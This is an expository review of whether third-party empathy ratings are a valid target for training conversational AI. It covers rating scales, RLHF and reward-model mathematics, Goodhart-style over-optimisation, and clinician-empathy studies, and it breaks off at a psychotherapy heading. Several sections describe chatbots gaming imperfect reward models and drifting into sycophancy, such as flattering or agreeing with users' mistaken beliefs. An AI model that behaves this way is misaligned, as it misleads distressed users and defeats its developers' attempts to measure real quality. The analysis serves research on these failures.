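# Whether Rater-Judged Empathy Is a Valid Target for Training Conversational AI

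## What empathy ratings measure and how they become a training signal

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, answer people in ordinary language, and most now run on large language models. People talk to them about illness, grief and fear as well as homework, so researchers want to know how empathic their replies are. Interest has grown quickly: *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (Howcroft, Benford and colleagues, 2026) found that a major computer-science preprint archive had 2 papers from 2015 with "empathy" or a related word in the title or abstract, and 328 from 2025. To measure empathy, researchers usually have someone read a reply and score it. Developers can also use these scores in training, so that the next version of a chatbot writes more replies like those that scored well.

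An invented example shows why it matters who scores the replies. Someone writes, "My mum died three weeks ago. I've barely slept since, and I can't see the point of any of it." A short reply might be, "Three weeks with hardly any sleep, and now everything seems pointless. When you say that, are you thinking about ending your life?" Another reply, three paragraphs long, opens with "I'm heartbroken for you", tells the sender their feelings are completely valid, praises their courage in reaching out, and suggests a warm drink and some gentle self-care.

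An onlooker might well pick the long reply, which sounds much kinder. A clinician would probably pick the short one, because the message may hint at suicidal thoughts and only the short reply includes a question about them. The sender's preference is harder to predict, since the direct question could be a relief, or it could feel like an interrogation if they wanted comfort. How empathic a reply looks to an onlooker, how it feels to the recipient, and whether it helps them are therefore three separate questions.

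Real raters split in much the same way. In *Proxy patients' perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses*, Bouchard, MacFarlane and colleagues (2026) showed 198 women two scenes from genetic counselling, each with five replies written by counsellors, and asked which reply best conveyed understanding. Every reply was chosen by at least one woman. Participants most often chose replies containing "I'm sorry", which drew about 45% of the choices in each scene, but only about a fifth of the people who chose them gave sympathy as the reason. About half of all participants cited understanding, though the wording of the question may have prompted that answer. The women were analogue patients, meaning that they stood in for the recipient and rated replies to somebody else.

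### Kinds of empathy

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into three parts. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) defines cognitive empathy as recognising and understanding another person's emotional state, emotional empathy as resonating with that state while remaining aware that it belongs to someone else, and motivational empathy as concern for the person's welfare and a readiness to act on it. A friend of the bereaved sender might show all three by recognising that the sender is in despair as well as tired, feeling some of the sadness, and driving over.

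Medicine tends to use a narrower definition. *Exploration and confirmation of the latent variable structure of the Jefferson scale* (Hojat and LaNoue, 2014) defines clinical empathy as mainly cognitive: understanding the patient's experiences and concerns, being able to communicate that understanding, and intending to help. Hojat and LaNoue class strong shared feeling as sympathy, and assume that too much sympathy clouds a doctor's judgement but that understanding can never be excessive. Warmth, the degree to which a reply leads readers to infer friendly intent, is a looser idea than any of these. A reply can be warm without containing anything about the person it addresses.

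Empathy can also be divided into stages as it passes from one person to another. Bouchard and colleagues take this division from the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard, who described a cycle. A helper senses what someone is going through (felt empathy) and expresses that understanding in words or gestures (expressed empathy), which the other person may or may not perceive (perceived empathy). One stage doesn't always lead to the next. A doctor may feel a great deal but say nothing, or a patient may find a carefully worded sentence scripted.

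Studies can measure how empathic a chatbot's replies seem without settling whether it feels anything. Raters see only the text, so if nobody tells them who wrote it, they have no reason to score two identical replies differently, whatever the writers felt. Howcroft and colleagues add that health care usually defines empathy without requiring clinicians to share a patient's feelings, so the objection that AI cannot be empathic because it cannot feel holds chatbots to a stricter standard than doctors. Rubin and colleagues think this leaves out something patients care about. They argue that human empathy takes time and effort, so it signals to recipients that they matter, whereas a chatbot would respond just as keenly to anyone. But this argument applies to recipients who know they are talking to a machine, and researchers can test it by varying what they tell people about the author.

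### The rating instruments

Empathy scores are observer-rated when they come from outside the conversation, whether from a crowdworker, a clinician, a trained coder or a language model. Scores from the person addressed are called recipient-rated or, in medicine, patient-reported. The main instruments differ in who fills them in and what the rater judges.

| Instrument | Who fills it in | What they judge | Sample item | Scoring |
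|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE measure | Patient | One consultation | How good the practitioner was at "really listening" | 10 items, total 10–50 |
| Jefferson patient scale | Patient | Their own doctor | "My doctor understands my emotions, feelings and concerns" | 5 items, total 5–35 |
| Jefferson self-report scale | Clinician or student | Their own outlook | "My patients feel better when I understand their feelings" | 20 items, total 20–140 |
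| EPITOME | Trained coder | One written reply | Whether the reply tries to explore the person's experiences and feelings | 3 dimensions, each 0–2 |
| Single-item rating | Usually an onlooker | A reply or a conversation | Whether the replies showed an understanding of the person's feelings | Often 1–5 |

CARE (Consultation and Relational Empathy) is meant to measure a practitioner's ability to understand the patient's situation, to communicate that understanding and check its accuracy, and to act on it helpfully, as Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015) explain in *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses*. Its last two items cover helping the patient take control and making a plan together, so it measures much more than kind wording. Patients tend to give high scores. In *How empathic is your healthcare practitioner?*, Howick, Steinkopf and colleagues (2017)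 pooled 64 groups of patients and found an average of 40.48 out of 50, and they warn that some patients may score high to please the practitioner.

Patients complete the shorter Jefferson scale about their doctor, while clinicians complete the longer one about themselves. Many items on the longer scale concern whether empathy matters in medicine. A doctor could sincerely agree that it does and still write curt messages. In *Patient perceptions of physician empathy, satisfaction with physician, interpersonal trust, and compliance*, Hojat, Louis and colleagues (2010) grouped 29 doctors by self-reported empathy and found no significant difference between the groups in their patients' ratings.

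EPITOME is the instrument closest to chatbot work, because its makers built it for single written replies. In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) trained eight crowdworkers to code about 10,000 exchanges from online peer-support forums. The coders scored each reply 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on three dimensions. Emotional reactions express warmth or concern, as in "Everything will be fine" (weak) or "I feel really sad for you" (strong). Interpretations convey an understanding of what the person feels, as in "I understand how you feel" (weak) or "This must be terrifying" (strong). Explorations ask about what the person has left unsaid, as in "What happened?" (weak) or "Are you feeling alone right now?" (strong).

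Under these rules, the short reply to the bereaved sender would probably get 0 for emotional reactions, 2 for interpretations and 2 for explorations. The long one might get 2, 1 and 0, so which reply counts as more empathic depends on how an analyst weights the dimensions. A reply that gives only advice or facts, such as a helpline number, gets 0 on all three, however useful it is. Sharma and colleagues also note that expressed empathy may differ from what support seekers perceive. They did not collect seekers' own ratings, which are hard to obtain in such a sensitive setting and carry ethical risks.

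Single-item ratings are the easiest to collect and the least precise. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examines one from a widely used dataset, which measures empathy as a whole with a single question about understanding. The paper compares it with a nine-part questionnaire on which onlookers estimate how far a reply would make the recipient feel understood, validated, cared for and so on. The longer questionnaire still records an onlooker's guess about someone else's feelings. Some studies ask raters to score "empathy" without defining it, so each rater has to supply a definition. Those definitions vary. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) cites an original study and a replication in which people differed widely over items from academic empathy scales.

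### Reliability, validity and the statistics

Reliability is the degree to which different items, or different raters, lead to the same score. A measure can be consistent across items but not across raters. In the study by Bikker and colleagues, 774 patients rated 17 nurses with CARE, and their answers to its ten items were highly consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.97, where 1 is the maximum). But it took about 60 patients per nurse to distinguish between nurses with a reliability of 0.6, partly because 48% of consultations received the full 50 points, which left little variation in the scores.

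For agreement between two raters on an ordered scale, a common statistic is weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kumar and colleagues use the quadratic version, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so on EPITOME's scale a 0 against a 2 counts four times as much as a 0 against a 1. By convention, 0.2 to 0.4 is fair agreement, 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate, and anything higher is substantial. Kumar and colleagues consider these bands arbitrary and prefer to ask how well experts agree with one another on the same question.

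Construct validity is the degree to which scores behave as the concept predicts, correlating more strongly with measures of related things than with measures of different ones. In the nurse study, CARE scores correlated 0.54 with overall satisfaction and only 0.19 with enablement, the patients' sense that they could cope with their illness, a pattern the scale's makers had predicted. The Jefferson patient scale correlated 0.93 with satisfaction. Hojat and colleagues treat this as support for the scale, but such a high correlation also suggests that patients were reporting how much they liked their doctor, which is hard to separate from empathy.

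Criterion validity is the degree to which scores track something outside the scale that matters in its own right, such as a doctor's conduct or a patient's recovery. In a study by Hojat and colleagues, patients over 50 whose doctor had recommended a colonoscopy rated that doctor's empathy at 30.8 on average, compared with 24.7 among those whose doctor had not. To compare such gaps across scales, researchers divide the difference between two means by a standard deviation, usually one pooled from both groups. The result is called a standardised mean difference, or Cohen's d, and values near 0.2 are conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Dividing the 6.1-point gap here by the whole sample's standard deviation of 7.8 gives 0.78. This is fairly weak evidence of validity, because patients reported both the empathy and the recommendation on the same form, and only 20% of those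 who received the survey returned a usable one.

A scale that passes such tests is a valid measure for the kind of material researchers tried it on. Passing doesn't show that the scale is a valid target, meaning that it still tracks empathy after a model has been trained to score higher on it.

### From a rating to a trained chatbot

Chatbots are usually trained on human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this preference training as largely a matter of style. In one of his examples, a user panicking about a presentation could get a brusque "You'll be fine" or a reply that first acknowledges the stress.

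The process begins with a model that can already follow instructions. The developer has it write two replies to the same message, and a rater picks the better one. The developer stores the message, the chosen reply and the rejected reply as preference data. Developers can also use scores on a scale by pairing a high-scoring reply with a lower-scoring one and treating the first as preferred. Lambert notes that even when raters mark how strongly they prefer a reply, developers have often reduced the answer to a win or loss. The preferred reply may also be a bad one, because the data would still mark one reply as preferred if both missed a sign of danger.

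Next the developer fits a reward model, typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, r, for any reply. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from a simple model of choice. Each reply has an underlying value, its reward. The rater perceives that value plus some random noise and picks the reply that looks better. The formula follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. When two replies have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being picked. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 has a 0.73 probability, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 0.95 probability.

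Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to assign high probability to the choices raters made. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A but the model scored B higher by 1, the penalty is 1.31; if the model scored A higher by 1, it is 0.31. Over thousands of pairs, reducing this penalty raises the scores of replies with the features that winning replies share. The penalty depends only on differences between scores, so a reward has no natural zero and no level that means "empathic enough".

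Then comes reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual objective:

maximise: average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance term keeps the chatbot from drifting into strange text that scores well, and β sets its strength. Zeng and colleagues show that the ideal solution multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β). Suppose 73% of raters prefer the long reply to the bereaved sender, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1, and the original chatbot wrote both replies equally often. With β at 1, the trained chatbot would favour the long reply 73% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, it would write the long reply about 22,000 times as often as the short one. Real training does not reach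 this ideal exactly, but it can make the chatbot almost always write the reply that only a modest majority of raters prefer.

Direct preference optimisation pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. Rearranging the ideal solution just described gives a reply's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model, plus a term that depends only on the message. That term is the same for two replies to the same message, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The developer can therefore train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, raising the chosen reply's probability relative to the rejected one's.

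Users and language models can also supply the choices, in place of paid raters. Many applications have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some show users two replies and record which they pick. These signals come from the person who received the reply, but a thumbs-up may mean that the reply was correct, quick or flattering, and it doesn't rate empathy separately. Language models can score or compare replies according to written instructions, at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

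Lambert raises an open question, which he attributes to the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. The worry is that prompt writers may reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. Having someone else judge may reduce that risk, but the developer then gets only an onlooker's view of how the reply would feel to the user.

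## Theoretical arguments for and against training on empathy ratings

Whether third-party empathy ratings are good enough to train on depends partly on how supportive messages work. If a message helps by making the recipient feel understood, then rating how understanding it sounds at least measures a relevant quality. Defenders of empathic AI start from this point.

### The case for using the ratings

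Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, consider how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel, leaving aside whether a machine can have empathy. The four had previously disagreed about whether empathy is a good thing, but they agree that people who perceive empathy can feel understood, validated and cared for, and that more of this could improve human welfare. They also tried ChatGPT on prompts inspired by classic psychology experiments. Unlike people, it didn't avoid expressing empathy for strangers, express less of it over time, or favour some ethnic or religious groups over others. This was informal testing of one chatbot, but it explains why they see potential benefits in empathic AI.

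Opponents of AI empathy supply some of the best support for the idea that perceived empathy matters. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) lists three ways empathy improves medical care. Patients tell more of their history to a doctor who seems attuned to them. They follow treatment more often if they trust the doctor, and they trust doctors who seem concerned about worrying news. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when they discussed their diagnosis coped better afterwards. The paper concludes that the clinician has to feel something, but each of these benefits depends on what the patient perceives.

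A chatbot that sounds cold may also drive away people who need help. *Existing Barriers Faced by and Future Design Recommendations for Direct-to-Consumer Health Care Artificial Intelligence Apps* (2023) reviewed 32 studies, and in eight of them users found the AI impersonal or lacking in empathy. Five linked this to consequences such as frustration, reluctance to use the app and, in one case, effects on later treatment. Howcroft and colleagues also link a lack of empathy to people avoiding care. The question about suicide in the short reply to the bereaved sender is useful only if she stays to answer it.

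Defenders also make a practical argument. A developer would ideally train on what happened to the sender, but that information arrives weeks later, if at all, and the outcome depends on much besides one reply. Raters can score a reply as soon as the chatbot has written it, and training a reward model takes thousands of such judgements. For this argument to hold, the scores only have to be better than the alternatives a developer actually has.

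### From the onlooker's score to the recipient's good

An onlooker may misjudge what the recipient feels. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "highly proficient expressions of empathy could still leave receivers cold", and they call for research that starts with recipients. Montemayor and colleagues suggest a reason. They define empathy as imagining how a particular person feels in a particular situation, which is different from knowing how people generally feel. A rater who sees only one message can mostly judge whether a reply would suit a typical sender. "I'm heartbroken for you" probably suits the typical bereaved person, but it may annoy someone who has heard it from everyone at the funeral.

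Hiring more raters helps only if their mistakes differ. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, points out that raters often work under the same conditions and may therefore share a bias, which checking for agreement would not remove. For example, twenty raters could all prefer a long reply when the person who sent the message would have preferred a short one.

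Asking senders to rate the replies they receive would deal with that problem, but senders may like replies that don't help them. Rubin and colleagues note that therapy patients can be mistaken about their own needs, asking for practical tools when they need care, or the reverse. Inzlicht and colleagues worry that unconditional empathy could encourage harmful behaviour, for instance by validating someone's wish to exploit a person close to them.

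Switching to recipients as raters might even make this worse, because people who judge replies to their own prompts may reward sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest, without testing the idea, that this happens because such raters share any mistaken belief in the prompt, so agreement looks right to them.

Defenders answer that feeling understood and getting better usually go together. Rubin and colleagues report a substantial correlation between the success of therapy and the empathy that therapists express and patients perceive. But that correlation comes from human therapists, who had not gone through thousands of rounds of training to raise their patients' scores. Critics expect such training to widen both the gap between onlookers' and recipients' judgments and the gap between liking a reply and benefiting from it.

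### Goodhart's law and reward over-optimisation

Critics expect training on empathy ratings to follow Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." A few inflated scores barely affect the average in a survey, which doesn't select replies by score. But training favors high-scoring replies, and the replies that raters overvalue are over-represented among them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item's value.

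A developer may get little warning that optimising against a reward model will produce poor replies. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a chatbot writes a good reply (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a fair one (0.6) 49% of the time and a poor one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. Over the chatbot's ordinary output, these scores correlate about 0.88 with quality, which would be a very good result in most validation studies. Yet the poor reply has the highest score, so strong enough optimisation would make the chatbot write it almost every time.

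Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on an earlier generation of language models. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels and then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models. They did this by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n selection, in which the chatbot writes n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on climbing. For best-of-n, the gold score followed this curve:

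gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the statistical distance between the optimised and original chatbots, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks when d reaches a/2b. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Penalising distance from the original chatbot had much the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in direct preference optimisation and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model.

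According to Gao and colleagues, random noise in the scores makes the real gain smaller than the apparent one but doesn't eliminate it. They attribute the actual decline mostly to replies becoming less like those the reward model was trained on, which makes its scores less reliable.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the exercise with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the two were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. The same pattern held when the researchers randomly reversed a third of the labels. Raters often disagree about empathy, and this result suggests that training can still work despite a lot of random disagreement.

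Neither experiment includes consistently biased raters, since the gold model is right by definition. The main worry with empathy ratings is that the labels may not match what people really want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such a mismatch would be a further source of over-optimisation, which their setup does not cover.

Shapira and colleagues analyse how training on rater preferences can increase sycophancy. If raters favour replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement higher. Optimisation then increases agreement whenever the original chatbot's agreeing replies tend to earn more reward than its other replies. To see how common this is, they had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions in which the user had hinted at a wrong answer. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly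 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, so optimisation amplified both good and bad tendencies in the reward. The study tested factual errors rather than conversations about grief, but Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement partly because they pick whichever reply feels more supportive.

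Optimising an imperfect score doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that overrates every reply by the same amount does no damage, because it still ranks them correctly. Khalaf and colleagues show that, under certain mathematical conditions, true quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors are concentrated in the replies that optimisation favours.

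Developers can try to correct a known bias, for example by subtracting points for excessive reassurance. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show why it is hard to tell whether this has worked. When they penalised length during training, the model's replies became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another feature, even if the researcher knows the true value of every reply. That takes evidence from replies the newly trained model writes, and none of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough of it.

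A study that validates an empathy score on existing replies can't show that the score will still track how supportive replies are once a chatbot is trained to raise it.

### A worked example

Suppose every reply contains some amount of real support, T, and some amount of a thing that raters reward although it doesn't help, B, such as surplus reassurance. Across the chatbot's replies, T and B vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The rater's score and the reply's true value are:

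S = T + B

V = T − ½B²

Squaring B makes the penalty small for a small surplus and large for a large one. Before any selection, S is a fairly good measure of V. Their covariance is 1 and their variances are 2 and 1.5, so their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

Now the chatbot writes n replies and keeps the one with the highest S. T and B contribute equally to the score, so a reply with score S has on average S/2 of each, with a remaining variance of ½. The average of B² is then S²/4 + ½, which gives:

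expected V for a given S = S/2 − ½(S²/4 + ½) = S/2 − S²/8 − ¼

S behaves like a standard normal variable multiplied by √2. Let m be the mean of the largest of n standard normal draws, and q the mean of its square. The winning reply then has an average S of √2 × m and an average S² of 2q, so:

expected V of the winner = m/√2 − q/4 − ¼

With n = 16, m is 1.766 and q is 3.414, and the result is 1.25 − 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.15. The other rows are calculated the same way.

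| Replies to choose from (n) | Average winning score (S) | Average real support (T) | Average cost of the bias (½B²) | Average true value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.91 | −0.62 |

Defenders can point to the first few rows, where selecting on a flawed score is better than not selecting at all. Value peaks at n = 10. At n = 1,000, the selected reply contains more real support than in any other row but is still worse than a reply picked at random. Under the formula, expected value rises with the score until S reaches 2. About 92% of ordinary replies score below that, so a validation study could miss the decline.

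The example assumes that real support and bias are independent and equally variable, that neither has an upper limit, that too little reassurance does as much harm as too much, and that raters make no random errors. It also uses best-of-n selection, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. The result depends heavily on some of these assumptions. If the standard deviation of B were 0.5 instead of 1, choosing from 1,000 replies would give an expected value of 2.53, and choosing from more would raise it further. If the bias were harmless, so that V equalled T, value would rise indefinitely at half the rate of the score. So the example proves that a decent measure can fail as a target, but not that empathy ratings do. Whether they fail depends on how much of the variation in raters' scores comes from things that don't help, and on how harmful those things are in large amounts.

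### Whether simulated empathy deceives

Some critics would object even if the scores were perfect. Montemayor and colleagues call simulated empathy "manipulative and misleading to the recipient" because it triggers social responses that make sense only when another feeling creature is present. Rubin and colleagues consider it untruthful for a chatbot to claim to share someone's feelings, however well it words the claim. One of them, the psychologist Anat Perry, told Nautilus, in *Your Chatbot Friend Is Only Pretending to Like You*, that such a chatbot is "just faking it". According to *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), human empathy changes what recipients expect about closeness and future commitment, and empathy that takes little effort or is automated changes those expectations less.

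Other versions of the objection concern the relationship more than the feeling. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, in the Hastings Center Report, argues that patients can justifiably expect mutual recognition from whoever treats them, that honesty and respect for autonomy depend on it, and that chatbots can't provide it. *Why care resists coding* (2026) mainly criticizes AI that replaces contact between clinicians and patients, and is more open to AI that supports a clinician who remains accountable.

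Inzlicht and colleagues agree that hiding the source of the empathy would be dishonest and manipulative. They consider it an open question whether people will accept empathy that they know comes from a machine, but they cite some evidence that people can benefit from expressions of empathy they believe are simulated, much as viewers become absorbed in a television character.

Whether a score tracks support is a separate question from whether it is acceptable for a chatbot to provide support by claiming to have feelings. A score could track support perfectly and still reward a chatbot for lying about its feelings. A developer could also ban "I'm heartbroken for you" as dishonest without learning whether the phrase supports users as well as its ratings suggest.

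The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* describes nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, who found identical replies more supportive and caring when they believed a human had written them. If raters don't know who wrote a reply but users do, the ratings are collected under different conditions from those in which people will use the chatbot. This is a validity problem that researchers can measure without deciding whether a machine could ever care.

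### What each side predicts

Defenders and critics of training on empathy ratings can both accept that onlookers will often rate a chatbot's replies as more empathic than a clinician's, so that finding alone is weak evidence for either side. Defenders should also expect recipients to rank those replies in roughly the same order as onlookers do, and expect recipients who feel understood to disclose more, follow advice more often and recover better. Critics should expect recipients and onlookers to rank the replies differently, particularly when a message doesn't state what the sender really needs. They should also expect recipients' ratings to predict satisfaction much better than they predict health.

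Training experiments can test these arguments more directly. If defenders are right, a chatbot trained to score higher on empathy will keep more people in the conversation without becoming less accurate, less willing to disagree or less likely to ask about danger. If critics are right, it will get worse in all three ways as its score rises, even if the score was a good measure before training, and correcting one bias will often bring out another.

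*Better Call Reward* (2026), which concerns legal reasoning, proposes detecting over-optimisation by tracking the correlation between the training score and a trusted measure of quality during training. The correlation stays near 1 if the score is healthy but drifts towards zero or below if it is over-optimised. For empathy, the trusted measure would have to be something other than more empathy ratings. It would also have to be taken at several points in training, because in the worked example both sides can be right at different stages, and a single before-and-after comparison could fall on either side of the peak.

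## Studies of doctors and therapists: who rates the empathy and what the rating predicts

Defenders of training on empathy ratings expect people who feel understood to fare better afterwards. Researchers have tested this on human doctors and therapists for decades, using empathy ratings from patients, clinicians and outside observers. The observer ratings are the most relevant to a developer who pays outside observers to score a chatbot's replies, so it matters whether they predict how patients fare.

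### Cancer care

*The association of physician empathy with cancer patient outcomes* (Lelorain, Gehenne and colleagues, 2023) pooled 55 correlations between doctors' empathy and patients' outcomes, covering 12,976 people. About 45% of the outcomes concerned care itself, such as satisfaction, a third were psychological, such as distress, and 12% were physical. It excluded randomised trials, analogue patients and studies of communication training, so the correlations describe ordinary care.

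The average correlation was 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two measures therefore have about 5% of their variation in common, a share found by squaring the correlation.

The 95% confidence interval for that average, 0.18 to 0.27, shows only how precisely the researchers know the average. The prediction interval, −0.07 to 0.49, shows where the true correlation would probably fall in a new study of the same general kind. It is much wider because the true correlation seems to vary between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. If that variation follows a bell curve, the correlation would be negative in roughly 6% of settings. Lelorain and colleagues cite studies in which more empathy went with higher anxiety or a lower chance of giving up smoking. In interviews, some patients seemed to take unusual amounts of empathy as a sign that something was seriously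 wrong.

Results also depended on who did the rating, with patients' ratings correlating 0.23 with outcomes and ratings by researchers using coding systems only 0.05. Only 10 samples used such systems, mostly the Roter Interaction Analysis System. Lelorain and colleagues argue that these systems mainly record how doctors respond to emotion and may miss things patients value, such as genuine interest in them. A coder might also mark down a doctor who realises that a frightened patient wants the medical facts first. Under another system, NURSE, doctors earn credit for naming the patient's emotion and for praising the patient. Both can be out of place after bad news, when the emotion is obvious and praise doesn't fit how the patient feels. The long reply to the bereaved sender would earn credit under NURSE for praising her courage.

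The link was stronger when patients were receiving bad news (0.33, against 0.20 in other consultations) and when their cancer was advanced (0.30, against 0.09). It was much weaker in the 12 studies that followed patients over time (0.07 on average) than in studies that measured empathy and outcome at the same time (0.27).

These differences partly overlap, so the researchers also fitted a regression that included several of them at once. Its coefficients imply a correlation of 0.25 for a study that measures both things at the same time, uses patients' ratings and doesn't involve bad news. The expected correlation falls to 0.11 if the study follows patients over time, and to about −0.03 if it also uses coded ratings instead of patients' ratings. The average may also be inflated because some studies are missing. A standard correction for unpublished results reduced it to 0.13, although the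 more precise half of the studies still gave 0.23.

### Clinicians who rate themselves

Clinicians' self-ratings are a separate kind of evidence because clinicians, unlike observers, know what they meant to convey. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* (Hoffstädt, Stouthard and colleagues, 2020) compared self-ratings with patients' ratings in 41 consultations with women who had incurable breast cancer. After each consultation, the patient and the oncologist separately rated how much empathy the oncologist had shown, from 0 to 100. Patients gave an average of 85, and oncologists gave themselves an average of 62. The two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

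Only the patients' ratings, not the oncologists' self-ratings, were linked to how patients felt. Patients who rated empathy 10 points higher tended to report about 7 points more reduction in anxiety on a 100-point scale, half a point more satisfaction on a 10-point scale, and less emotional distress. However, the study was small, and the patients supplied both the empathy ratings and all the outcomes.

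*Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments* (Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues, 2018) was a larger study, covering 51 doctors and 945 of their patients in Brazil. The doctors completed the Jefferson self-report scale and a general empathy questionnaire, and the patients completed CARE and the Jefferson patient scale. The researchers averaged the patient scores for each doctor and found no significant correlation between those averages and the doctors' total scores. The part of the Jefferson self-report scale about taking the patient's perspective correlated 0.30 with the Jefferson patient scale.

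The paper's title is a little too strong, because 51 doctors are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Total scores on the two Jefferson scales had a correlation of 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.48. In *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients’ assessments of physicians-in-training empathy*, Bernardo, Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues (2019) followed up with 86 senior medical students and junior doctors and 566 patients, and found similarly weak correlations.

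In the 2018 study, patients' ratings also varied with the questionnaire and the setting. Scores on CARE and the Jefferson patient scale had a correlation of only 0.56, even though the same patients used both to rate the same doctors. The average CARE score was 43.5 at the private clinic and 38.2 at the public one. Differences between the doctors could explain that gap, but so could waiting times or the building.

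Therapists seem to have the same difficulty judging how they come across. In *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction*, therapists rated their own empathy higher when the conversation focused on emotions than when it focused on solutions, but clients' ratings of the therapists' empathy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Agreement is somewhat better on the therapeutic alliance, the working partnership between therapist and client. *A meta-analytic examination of client–therapist perspectives of the working alliance* (Tryon, Blackwell and Hammel, 2007) found an average correlation of 0.36 between therapists' and clients' ratings, with clients again giving the higher scores.

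In cancer care, however, Lelorain and colleagues found in a regression that doctors' self-ratings predicted outcomes better than patients' ratings did. That finding rests on three studies, and the researchers advise caution.

### A training course judged by patients and observers

Few studies collect patients' and observers' ratings of the same clinicians before and after training meant to improve their empathy. *Training residents in patient-centred communication and empathy* (Noordman, Post and colleagues, 2019) did so for a three-day course for residents (doctors training in a specialty) at a Dutch hospital. Nine residents started the course and seven finished. Different patients rated them before and after it, and an observer scored video recordings of the consultations. In interviews, the residents talked mostly about the course.

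The average patient-rated CARE score rose significantly, from 39.5 to 42.7 out of 50. The observer's empathy rating rose from 3.75 to 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, but this change was not statistically significant. The study was too small to show that the two changes differed, so it does not show that patients noticed an improvement the observer missed. The observer's scores were also unreliable. When a second observer scored a tenth of the recordings, the average kappa for agreement on communication skills was only 0.26.

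The observers agreed much better about computer use (a kappa of 0.75), and they found that it clearly improved after the course, with residents using the screen less intrusively. Noordman and colleagues suggest that patients may base their judgements of empathy partly on how doctors use the computer. A rater who read only a transcript would not see how the doctor used it.

Patients' empathy ratings rose after the course, but their anxiety after the consultation hardly changed (3.35 before the course and 3.33 after it). With so few patients and no control group, this doesn't show that empathy has no effect on anxiety.

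### Psychotherapy

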